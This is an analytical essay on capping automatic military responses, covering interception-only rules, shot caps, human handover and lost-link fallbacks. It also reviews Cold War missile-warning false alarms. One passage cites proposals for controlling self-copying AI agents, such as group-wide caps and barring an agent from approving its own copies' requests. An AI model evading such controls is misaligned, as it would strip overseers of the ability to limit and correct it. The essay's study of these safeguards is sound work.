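A military can cap its own return fire without anyone else's agreement. Such a cap is one of at least six limits that could keep an automatic response from growing. Each limit requires a condition the system can measure and an instruction for what to do when that condition holds, so the software does not have to understand a crisis.

| Limit | Trigger | What the system does | Cost |
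|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | A weapon is approaching | Stops the weapon and leaves the launcher alone | The attacker can fire again |
| Caps on shots, area and duration | The count, boundary or clock runs out | Stops firing | A bigger or longer attack gets through |
| No new border or domain | A response would land in another country, or would answer, say, a network attack with a missile | Responds only in the same place and by the same kind of means | The enemy gains a safe place to attack from |
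| Hands off nuclear warning and command | The target is, or may be, on a protected list | Neither attacks nor jams it | Some ordinary air defences become untouchable |
| Handover to a named person | The system nears a cap | Reports and waits | Lost time, and perhaps no answer |
| Safe behaviour without communication | No valid message for a set time | Follows a stated fallback, such as flying home | The enemy can trigger the fallback by jamming |

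### How the limits work

A rule that allows a system only to intercept incoming fire stops an exchange because the other side's machines have no return fire to respond to. But a ship can't rely on interception forever. If it stops each incoming missile with probability 0.95, its chance of stopping twenty in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone will eventually have to decide whether to attack the launcher, and the rule only prevents software from making that decision.

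CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, describes how the American military restricted its older autonomous weapons. CAPTOR, a 1979 mine that released a torpedo, sat in deep water and listened only for submarines. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

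A cap on time is often also a cap on area. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile searched the whole area that its target could have reached since launch. If the target's top speed is v and the missile flies for a time t, that area is

π(vt)²

A 30-knot ship can travel 15 nautical miles during a missile's 30-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 707 square nautical miles when the missile arrives. Halving the flight time quarters that area and the number of fishing boats the missile is likely to encounter.

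The count also has to cover everything that acts under the same authority. Ten copies of a program, each capped at five actions, can take fifty. For AI agents that copy themselves, Blycha and colleagues propose registering each copy when it is created and setting one limit for the whole group.

The ban on interfering with nuclear warning and command systems is the hardest to put into software, because a radar's signal is seldom enough to identify every network the radar serves. In Kaliningrad, for example, some air defences may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A cautious system would treat a radar as protected unless intelligence officers had cleared it beforehand. An enemy could exploit this by parking ordinary air-defence batteries beside a warning radar. People could still order an attack on the batteries, but they would know the risk.

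Handing decisions to a person works only if that person can keep up. Suppose an officer can decide two requests a minute and the system sends five. After ten minutes, 30 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 minutes. Blycha and colleagues suggest capping the rate of requests. Above that rate, the software would reduce what the agents may do until the responsible person catches up. They also suggest barring an agent from approving a request from a copy it created.

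For lost communication, someone has to choose how long a silence counts as a loss. Suppose headquarters sends a signal every second and each one fails with probability p. The average wait before k failures in a row is

(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p)) seconds

If signals come once a second and each has a 10% chance of being missed, a system that gives up after three misses in a row will do so by accident about every 18 minutes. A system that waits for six will do so about every 13 days. Real radio failures tend to arrive in bursts, so the true interval is shorter than 13 days, but waiting a few extra seconds still makes these accidents much rarer.

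Until 2023, Pentagon policy explicitly barred uncrewed vehicles carrying semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. The current policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such clause. Its general requirement to stop or ask an operator applies only when a weapon can't finish an engagement within its intended limits. An autonomous weapon that loses contact while still within those limits is apparently allowed to continue.

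### Looser limits in a crisis

The right cap depends on how likely an attack is. A ship might be allowed to fire four interceptors automatically in peacetime, 12 in a crisis and its whole stock in a war, for the same reason that a commander may fire on weaker evidence when attacks are common. But the other side may notice the change, perhaps because more radars switch on or weapons that used to wait now react at once.

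Loosening a system's limits is more alarming to an opponent if governments that aren't planning an attack rarely do it. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 2% chance that the ship's government is about to attack. It believes that a government planning an attack would loosen its limits with probability 0.9, and that a government that was frightened but not planning an attack would do so with probability 0.3. When the opponent sees looser limits, its estimate of the odds of an attack triples, and the probability rises from 2% to nearly 6%. It may then loosen its own limits, which the first government will interpret in the same way.

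By the same calculation, loosening a limit would reveal nothing about a government's intentions if frightened governments did it just as often as aggressive ones. Caps on interceptors come fairly close, since any government that expects missiles wants a higher cap. Permission to fire automatically at launchers is much more useful to an attacker, so a commander should not loosen the limits on it when the alert level rises. Practicing the remaining changes regularly in peacetime would make them look more ordinary.

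A higher cap should also expire, perhaps after 12 hours, unless someone renews it. Otherwise an officer has to propose lowering the defences during a crisis, which few will want to do.

### A ship under missile attack

A warship is on crisis alert 100 km off a hostile coast. A shore battery fires a missile at it every ten seconds, and the ship fires two interceptors at each one. The ship's software may fire up to 12 interceptors within ten minutes without asking, and only towards the coast.

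The software alerts a named officer 30 seconds into the attack, when it has fired eight interceptors at the first four missiles. The seventh missile, at 60 seconds, would be the first the cap leaves uncovered. The officer therefore has 30 seconds to release another 12 interceptors, and has to be aboard because there is no time to consult headquarters.

The cap exists mainly in case the missiles are not real and the ship has fired eight interceptors at a radar fault or at its own side's aircraft. The officer should ask whether any lookout or other sensor has detected a missile or an explosion. If there is no answer in time, the long-range interceptors hold fire while the gun and decoys keep working. The gun needs no shot cap because it reaches only about 2 km. A captain who expected a mass attack might reasonably choose the opposite default and let the interceptors keep firing until somebody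 stopped them.

The cap restricts only the automatic mode, so the crew can still fire by hand in self-defence.

These rules do not let the software fire at the battery. A person must order that, after considering that the battery is on another state's soil. The launcher can get away during the delay, since a truck driving at 60 km/h covers 5 km in five minutes. The ship may automatically jam the missiles' own homing radars, but not the coastal radar that found the ship, because that radar may also feed a nuclear warning network. All these limits still apply if the ship loses contact with its fleet. Otherwise, the enemy could trigger an automatic strike by jamming the ship's radio.

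### A military network under cyber attack

Inside its own network, a military can block traffic, disconnect an infected computer or switch to a backup. It owns the machines, and it can undo most of these steps. Acting in somebody else's network means breaking into their computer, often in a third country. Attackers usually route their work through machines they have taken over, so the server that appears to be attacking may belong to a hospital. Ownership and permission matter more than geography. A server abroad that an ally has agreed to let the military defend is more like the military's own network than a stranger's computer in its own country is.

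American policy has long distinguished defense inside a network from action outside it. The 2018 joint doctrine on cyberspace operations calls the first "internal defensive measures" and the second "response actions", which need a properly coordinated military order. President Obama's 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act without that approval.

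President Trump replaced that directive in 2018. The new one was secret, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authority to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. A 2018 law allowed action abroad against continuing cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, once national leaders had determined that such a campaign existed. These measures move authority between officials but do not by themselves allow an official to delegate it to a program. The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace.

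On a network, the intercept-only rule lets software block an attack automatically but not enter the attacker's computers. Blocking rarely provokes anyone. Once the block holds, a request to act abroad can go to an official with the authority to approve it, who can check who owns the target machine and whether it also carries nuclear command traffic. The domain limit rules out an automatic missile or jamming attack in reply.

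A cap on how many computers a defence system may disconnect without asking limits the damage from a false alarm, but it can also hold the system back during a real attack. Suppose a faulty update makes every computer on a network of 10,000 look infected. Without a cap, the system would disconnect them all. With a cap of 200, it would stop there and ask an administrator for approval. But a worm as fast as Slammer could spread from one machine to all 10,000 in under two minutes, before the administrator had read the alert.

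A workable compromise is to let the software take a coarse, easily reversed action when it reaches the cap. For example, it could close the links between parts of the network. A short list of links must stay open, such as the one between a radar and its missile battery. If one part loses contact with the administrators, its software should keep applying the last approved blocks and take no new kind of action.

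### A drone group that loses contact near a border

Suppose twenty armed drones are patrolling their own side of a tense border in peacetime, 5 km from the line, when someone jams their radio link. At 30 m/s, they would cross the border in less than three minutes if they flew straight at it.

The named person is now out of reach, so the handover rule can't help and any protection must already be on board. Blycha and colleagues describe something similar in a fictional exercise with an unarmed rescue drone in the mountains. A chip in the drone checks each manoeuvre against the mission's rules, with or without a radio link. The drone's authority ends at limits set before launch. If commanders cancel the mission while the link is down, the order stops the drone once the link returns.

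If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drones will slowly lose track of where they are. If the error grows by 2 metres a second, a drone's estimated position could be wrong by 1.2 km after ten minutes. If its weapon has a range of 1 km, it would have to keep at least 2.2 km from the border by its own estimate. It would be simpler to send the group home after a minute.

Border guards may fire warning shots over drones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and starts or recommends return fire. A drone seldom carries anything that can stop a bullet, so its nearest equivalent to intercepting is to dodge and leave. The guards may learn that a few rifle shots drive the drones away, but this is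 tolerable because nobody is aboard and a lost drone costs only money.

The US Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from its senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles against *materiel* targets. Its directive defines supervision as an operator's ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator cannot do that when the link is jammed, which is when the drones would start to shoot, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

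If the shot cap allows the group ten shots in all and the group splits into two halves that can't communicate, each half could fire ten, for a total of twenty. It is safer to give ten drones one shot each before take-off and the others none, even though some of the armed drones will be in the wrong place.

If the drones lose their link, the best fallback seems to be returning home along a corridor that friendly air defenders know about, since friendly air defenders shot down a Tornado in 2003. Landing on the spot would risk handing the drones to the other side, and circling would only use up the battery. An enemy could still jam the link to make the patrol leave. That loss is acceptable in peacetime, but in a war commanders might let each drone finish an attack on a fixed target that a person had already picked, provided the attack began before a set time.

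### Rules in force and rules only proposed

Work wrote his seven principles for the Pentagon to adopt and to promote abroad. In short, they are:

1. A responsible chain of human command directs every use of such weapons and sets the rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill, which includes switching on an autonomous weapon.
3. People can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.
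4. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone, within authorised limits that include space and time.
6. That original decision satisfies the requirement for human judgment, so keeping a person in or on the loop afterwards is optional.
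7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and must have any unintended attack on noncombatants investigated.

Work defends the sixth principle with the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small anti-tank charges, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. He adds that a universal duty to supervise could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which are less accurate. His argument is persuasive for a bomb whose charges all fall within a few acres, but less so for a defence system that stays on for weeks, because the decision to switch it on may be long out of date.

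The principles also do little about escalation. They address weapons that hit the wrong target. Two ships could exchange missiles until one sank without breaking any of the seven principles, provided every shot was intended, lawful and within its limits. Only the fifth comes close to addressing escalation, and it leaves others to set the limits.

The table shows how these and other rules stood in early December 2026.

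| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| US weapons finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | In force, except for mines and cyberspace capabilities |
| Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off | In force, with the same exceptions |
| Work's seven principles | Proposed in 2021 |
| Every system allows supervision, termination and manual control | Proposed in the US Senate in June 2026 |
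| Authority lapses at preset limits when the link fails | Proposed by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026 |
| Intercept only, no new border or domain, hands off nuclear warning | Absent from the directive, though commanders can order them for an operation |

The Senate proposal conflicts with Work's sixth principle, since it would make supervision compulsory. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also create a store of records on failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but that ban would not stop a conventional system from attacking another state's warning radars. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the wider defence bill on 8 December. It was not yet law, and the June wording may have changed in the negotiations.

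The rules in force may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September. In November, Blycha and colleagues saw no public evidence of an update.

Officials have made it less clear what the current directive requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it allows autonomous weapons, which have nobody in the loop. Work writes that the 2012 version did not require a person in or on the loop. Rules are even looser outside the United States; Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds no global agreement on military AI.

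### Whether an enemy can exploit the limits

An enemy who learns that a ship will fire 12 interceptors without human approval can send six cheap drones to use them up, then send the real missile. This is the main objection to caps, and a good one. Similar tricks work against limits on time or area.

A secret cap on how much a ship may fire without asking won't stay secret for long, because the enemy can send decoys until the ship stops firing. One such test may be enough. Changing the cap at random each day, say between 8 and 16, makes a test result less useful but doesn't help against an opponent who can send 20 decoys. Secrecy also has a diplomatic drawback, because a rival can't be reassured by a limit it doesn't know about.

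Layers help more. Behind the capped interceptors the ship still has decoys and a gun. If each of three layers independently lets through 20% of what reaches it, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, gets past them all. Blycha and colleagues use the same reasoning for legal safeguards on AI agents, and warn that it breaks down when safeguards fail together. Suppose that in 5% of attacks one radar fault blinds all three layers. The share that gets through is then

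0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

which is seven times as much. A gun with its own radar is worth more here than another launcher that depends on the ship's main one.

Quickly releasing more authority is the best of the replies when a person is close by. The ship's officer had 30 seconds and only needed to press one button to release 12 more interceptors, without approving each one. This fails for the drones because their link to the officer is jammed. Releasing more authority can also become a habit. An officer who releases more interceptors in every exercise, even when the instructors have planted a false attack, no longer limits the system. Releasing the extra authority before the attack would avoid the delay, but that is predelegation, which has its own dangers.

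The objection is much weaker against limits on striking back. An enemy who sends more weapons than the cap on interceptors lets a ship stop may sink it, but an enemy who knows that the ship's software will never fire at a launcher knows only that people will order the reply some minutes later. This argues for generous caps on stopping incoming weapons and very tight ones on return fire. The exception is an attack that might kill or cut off everyone who could order the reply, so a state that fears such an attack will find it hard to accept a tight cap.

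Adversaries can exploit looser limits too. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defense secretary that adversaries might cause hastily fielded weapons to hit friendly troops or civilians so that a host country would withdraw American basing rights. A system that stops after a few shots to ask permission would be less useful for that purpose.

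## The missile-warning precedent: checking an alarm before acting on it

Stopping to ask a person helps only if that person can find out, in the time left, whether the alarm is real. The United States has worked on this problem since about 1960, when it began building radars to detect Soviet nuclear missiles. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so warning officers have far longer than a ship's crew. They also need the time more, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. The American system has produced many false alarms, and officials described several in enough detail to show what revealed that each was false.

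### From a hot plume to the president

A missile's engine burns for several minutes after launch, and an infrared satellite can detect the heat almost at once. Ground radars detect the missile later, when it has risen high enough. *Dual phenomenology* is the requirement that both kinds of sensor confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The different principles matter because whatever fools one sensor will seldom fool the other. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles when the moon rose over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. A satellite that detects engine heat would have been very unlikely to register the moonrise as a missile attack.

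Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of fast launch procedures, estimated how the half-hour would pass in a Russian attack. The times below are from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the engines and alert the command posts |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
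| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| 17 to 20 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends any launch order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews check the order and launch the land-based missiles |
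| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads land |

In this timeline, the president hears the options before any radar has confirmed the attack. A president who waited for that confirmation would have between two and seven minutes left to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites a similar estimate of less than ten minutes for the whole decision. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

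In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to portraying the process as a conveyor belt towards launch. Officers and the president can go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and the president can always decide not to launch. They add that a signal must meet the two-sensor requirement before anyone assesses it as a viable threat. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a briefing at minute nine, unless a satellite report alone is enough to bring the president into a call.

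*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, gives the clearest public account of the intermediate steps. It describes three levels of conference call. In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have added the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

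| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

Many natural events resemble a missile's heat, and a less sensitive system might miss a real launch, so officers held about seven routine conferences a day and discussed a possible threat about every four days. The constant work probably helped, because officers practised dismissing false indications every day, whereas Patriot crews could go weeks without an error to catch. But it could also have taught officers to expect every alarm to be false. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown, then defense secretary, told President Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

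### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

*Launch on warning* means firing back before any warhead has landed, while *riding out* an attack means retaliating after the warheads land, with whatever survives. Officials often also call launch on warning "launch under attack". According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms identically during the Cold War, although the air force sometimes reserved "launch under attack" for a launch delayed until somebody had confirmed the attack.

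The argument for launching on warning is that missiles in known silos are easy targets. If an enemy expects them to be gone when its warheads arrive, it has less to gain by attacking. Brown supported the option for this reason as defense secretary. William Odom, a White House military aide, advised cancelling the option in 1979 because the warning systems were "just not good enough". He added that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. President Reagan later directed that the United States not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but keep Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch on warning.

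Much of the dispute is about how much a president loses by waiting. Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said he would rather build 10,000 missiles than launch on warning, because some would survive any attack. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option of a prompt launch, but they also find that Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy a large part of the American nuclear force, since it can't find the submarines at sea. This considerably weakens the case for launching quickly, because the United States could still retaliate even if it lost its land-based missiles by waiting.

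Russia appears to have a similar option. The National Security Archive reads President Putin's public remarks in October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia has a policy of striking back on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that allow nuclear use. The doctrine therefore permits Russia to launch on warning but does not require it to.

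China long relied on absorbing a nuclear attack before retaliating, and its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon's recent annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move towards launch on warning, called "early warning counterstrike", supported by new satellites, radars and missile silos. These assessments come from an opponent, and China has published little about how it would confirm an alarm or who would have to agree that it was real.

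### One alarm, two alarms and a shared fault

A simple calculation shows how much a second sensor is worth. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor would detect a real attack 99 times in 100, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 100. The numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a single alarm is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%

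Attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false, as with the missile classifier described earlier. If a second, independent sensor also reports one, both the 0.99 and the 0.01 are squared:

(0.00001 × 0.99²) / (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.01²) ≈ 9%

The sensors may also share a fault, such as a bad computer that receives data from both. If that fault triggers both alarms on one day in 1,000, it is ten times as common as two independent errors coinciding, which happens on one day in 10,000. The chance of a real attack when both alarms sound then falls to about 0.9%.

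| Evidence | Ordinary day (attack chance 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 9% |
| One alarm, and the other sensor finds nothing | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Two independent alarms | 9% | 91% |
| Two alarms, with a possible shared fault | 0.9% | 47% |

With these numbers, if a second sensor finds nothing, the chance of attack returns exactly to its value before the first alarm. But this applies only once the second sensor could have detected an attack. Four minutes after a launch in Russia, a radar in Greenland would detect nothing even if the attack were real, because the missiles would still be below its horizon.

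The calculation overstates how often independent false alarms match, because it counts two on the same day as agreement even if they are hours apart. If the alarms must come within ten minutes of each other, independent errors will match about 70 times less often, and two matching alarms on an ordinary day will mean an 88% chance of attack. With the shared fault, the chance is still only about 1%, because a bad computer triggers both alarms at the same moment. Stricter matching, or a third sensor connected to the same computer, would therefore add very little, so engineers have to find and separate what the sensors have in common.

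Requiring two alarms also raises the chance of missing a real attack. Each sensor misses one attack in 100, so about 2% of real attacks would not trigger both alarms. A state that can survive an attack and still retaliate can accept that risk much more easily than one that believes it must launch at once.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four one morning in October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a conference call. A single West Coast radar had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that it was chilling to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered raising the level of the call but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The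 object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The radar's confidence rating was of little use because it measured how well the track fitted a missile and took no account of other explanations.

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, meant for a test, got into NORAD's live warning computers. It also appeared at the other command posts, and NORAD's display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Brown's account to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), credits the direct links carrying sensor data to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers there had found anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force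 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the first false data to NORAD's formal assessment.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews were boarding their aircraft. Brown wrote his memo within two weeks of the event, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

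Investigators never found out exactly how the test data had crossed over. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that they could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD had earlier asked for separate computers for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the air force set up a separate test site for $16 million, which GAO expected to prevent a repeat (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). Moving the tests worked even though nobody understood the original failure.

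The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes its bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles.

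NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed nothing wrong. That was useful evidence, but NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Officers noticed that the numbers followed no plausible pattern and differed between command posts, and that no sensor had detected a missile. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the right people recognised the data as false within two or three minutes.

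Closing the incident took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also set off protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

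NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. On 6 June the false missile warnings returned, and a program engineers had installed to catch them failed. Bomber crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO counts the incident as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, states that officers kept it below that level.

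One of these alarms may have nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call better.

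The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD stopped using blank attack reports as test messages, added error checks, and installed a display that showed its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. In testimony in 1985, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are defensible, because the bomber crews did react but nobody came near to ordering a launch. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, was more worried that officers might have gone further if one had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The table above supports his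 concern, since the same two alarms are ten times as likely to be real in a crisis as on an ordinary day, and officers would be right to take them more seriously.

The record of success is also short. Officers with only an even chance of catching each serious false alarm would still catch four in a row one time in 16. Brown credited "human safeguards", and people did make the right judgements, because they could check a faulty display against the sensors' own data. The Patriot crews in 2003 largely lacked such data.

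### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

The Soviet records are much poorer. The usual account of 26 September 1983 comes mainly from the later recollections of Stanislav Petrov and other Soviet officers. Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when a recently introduced system reported one American missile, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarms. Petrov reported them as false within minutes, before ground radars could have detected missiles from the United States, and the radars later found nothing.

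Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The small number was good evidence against a mass attack, though a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have looked similar. He didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he reported. But U.S.-Soviet relations were bad enough that a false report could have been very dangerous. A secret American review in 1990, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

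On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising off Norway, on a path that at first resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The missile warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Continued tracking showed, in under ten minutes by most accounts, that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the warning.

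A second kind of sensor might only have confirmed the mistake, because the rocket was real and its engine was hot. The Americans had a milder case in March 1980, when the Soviet navy launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) recorded that one flew so unusually that its possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Two sensors can establish that a missile exists, but officers need longer tracking or a message from whoever launched it to learn where it is going and why.

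### What faster systems can borrow

Independent sensors are the most useful feature of missile warning to copy. A navy could require a ship's radar and an infrared camera to detect the same threat before its long-range interceptors fire automatically. A machine can compare the two in milliseconds. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check the processed picture against the sensors' own data, and software can do the same before every shot.

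Grades of confidence also work at high speed, provided each grade leads to a different action. At medium confidence a ship might launch decoys and turn its gun towards the threat, and at high confidence it would fire. The grade should also account for other explanations for the signal, which the Oregon radar's "high confidence" did not.

Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines on doubtful data because the step was minor and easy to reverse. White House planners had noted by 1960 that bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled. Faster systems can also respond in reversible stages, but an opponent may detect them. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, and a Pentagon official could not rule it out. A ship that points its fire-control radar at a doubtful track runs the same risk. Each stage should also require its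 own trigger, to prevent a repeat of 3 June, when a call to cancel an alarm launched an aircraft.

Keeping test data away from live systems matters even more for automatic weapons than for missile warning. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on the real warning screens. If false tracks from an exercise reached a ship in automatic mode, its weapons could fire before anyone noticed. Crews should run exercises with false tracks on separate equipment or with the weapons physically disconnected, and routine test messages should never look like attack warnings with only the numbers left blank.

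A ship attacked by a fast sea-skimming missile has no time for such a conference. The missile arrives about 32 seconds after it crosses the horizon, whereas in November 1979 well-placed officers needed up to a minute to find the first anomalies and nearly six to dismiss the attack. Missile warning is also safer than its timetable suggests because a country can do nothing and retaliate later from submarines, an option the ship lacks. The ship's best substitute is the intercept-only rule, which leaves people time to confer before any attack on the launcher.

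### AI in early warning

Public American policy on AI is firmer about launching nuclear weapons than about detecting an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. A law for the 2025 fiscal year states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order.

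The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, and an attack warning informs those decisions. In February 2026 a senior defense official made a narrower promise to The Washington Post, quoted in *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki, of a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". A system that gave the president a false warning of an attack could comply with the second promise and break the first. One sentence to a newspaper may not signal a change of policy, but the government could easily clear up the difference.

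The first argument for AI is the amount of data. The Space Force plans to spread missile-warning sensors across many satellites in lower orbits, and analysts will need software to combine the sensors' data. New cruise missiles and manoeuvring weapons are harder to track than the missiles the old system was built for. A program could also spot a disagreement between command posts within a second, which would have helped in June 1980.

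AI might help most before any launch. Chambers and colleagues write that America's daily monitoring of the routine behaviour of rival nuclear forces has weakened since the Cold War. Software that noticed unusual movements of submarines or mobile launchers could give officials hours to consult instead of minutes. It would also affect how they interpreted every later alarm. If it wrongly persuaded them that the chance of attack had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, they would take two independent alarms to mean a 91% chance of attack when the correct figure was 9%.

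The main objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test the software on missile tests, ordinary days and simulations. By the same arithmetic as for a ship's classifier, showing that it gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take more than 800 years without a false alarm. Simulations are quicker, but they include only the problems somebody thought of, and nobody had anticipated the moonrise, sunlit clouds and faulty chip that caused past false alarms.

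A single AI system that merged satellite and radar data could also undo the benefit of having both. An error in it would be a shared fault, like the one in the NORAD device that sent false missile warnings to several command posts. Tampering could have the same effect, and Chambers and colleagues already warn that a third party might hack the warning system and insert false data.

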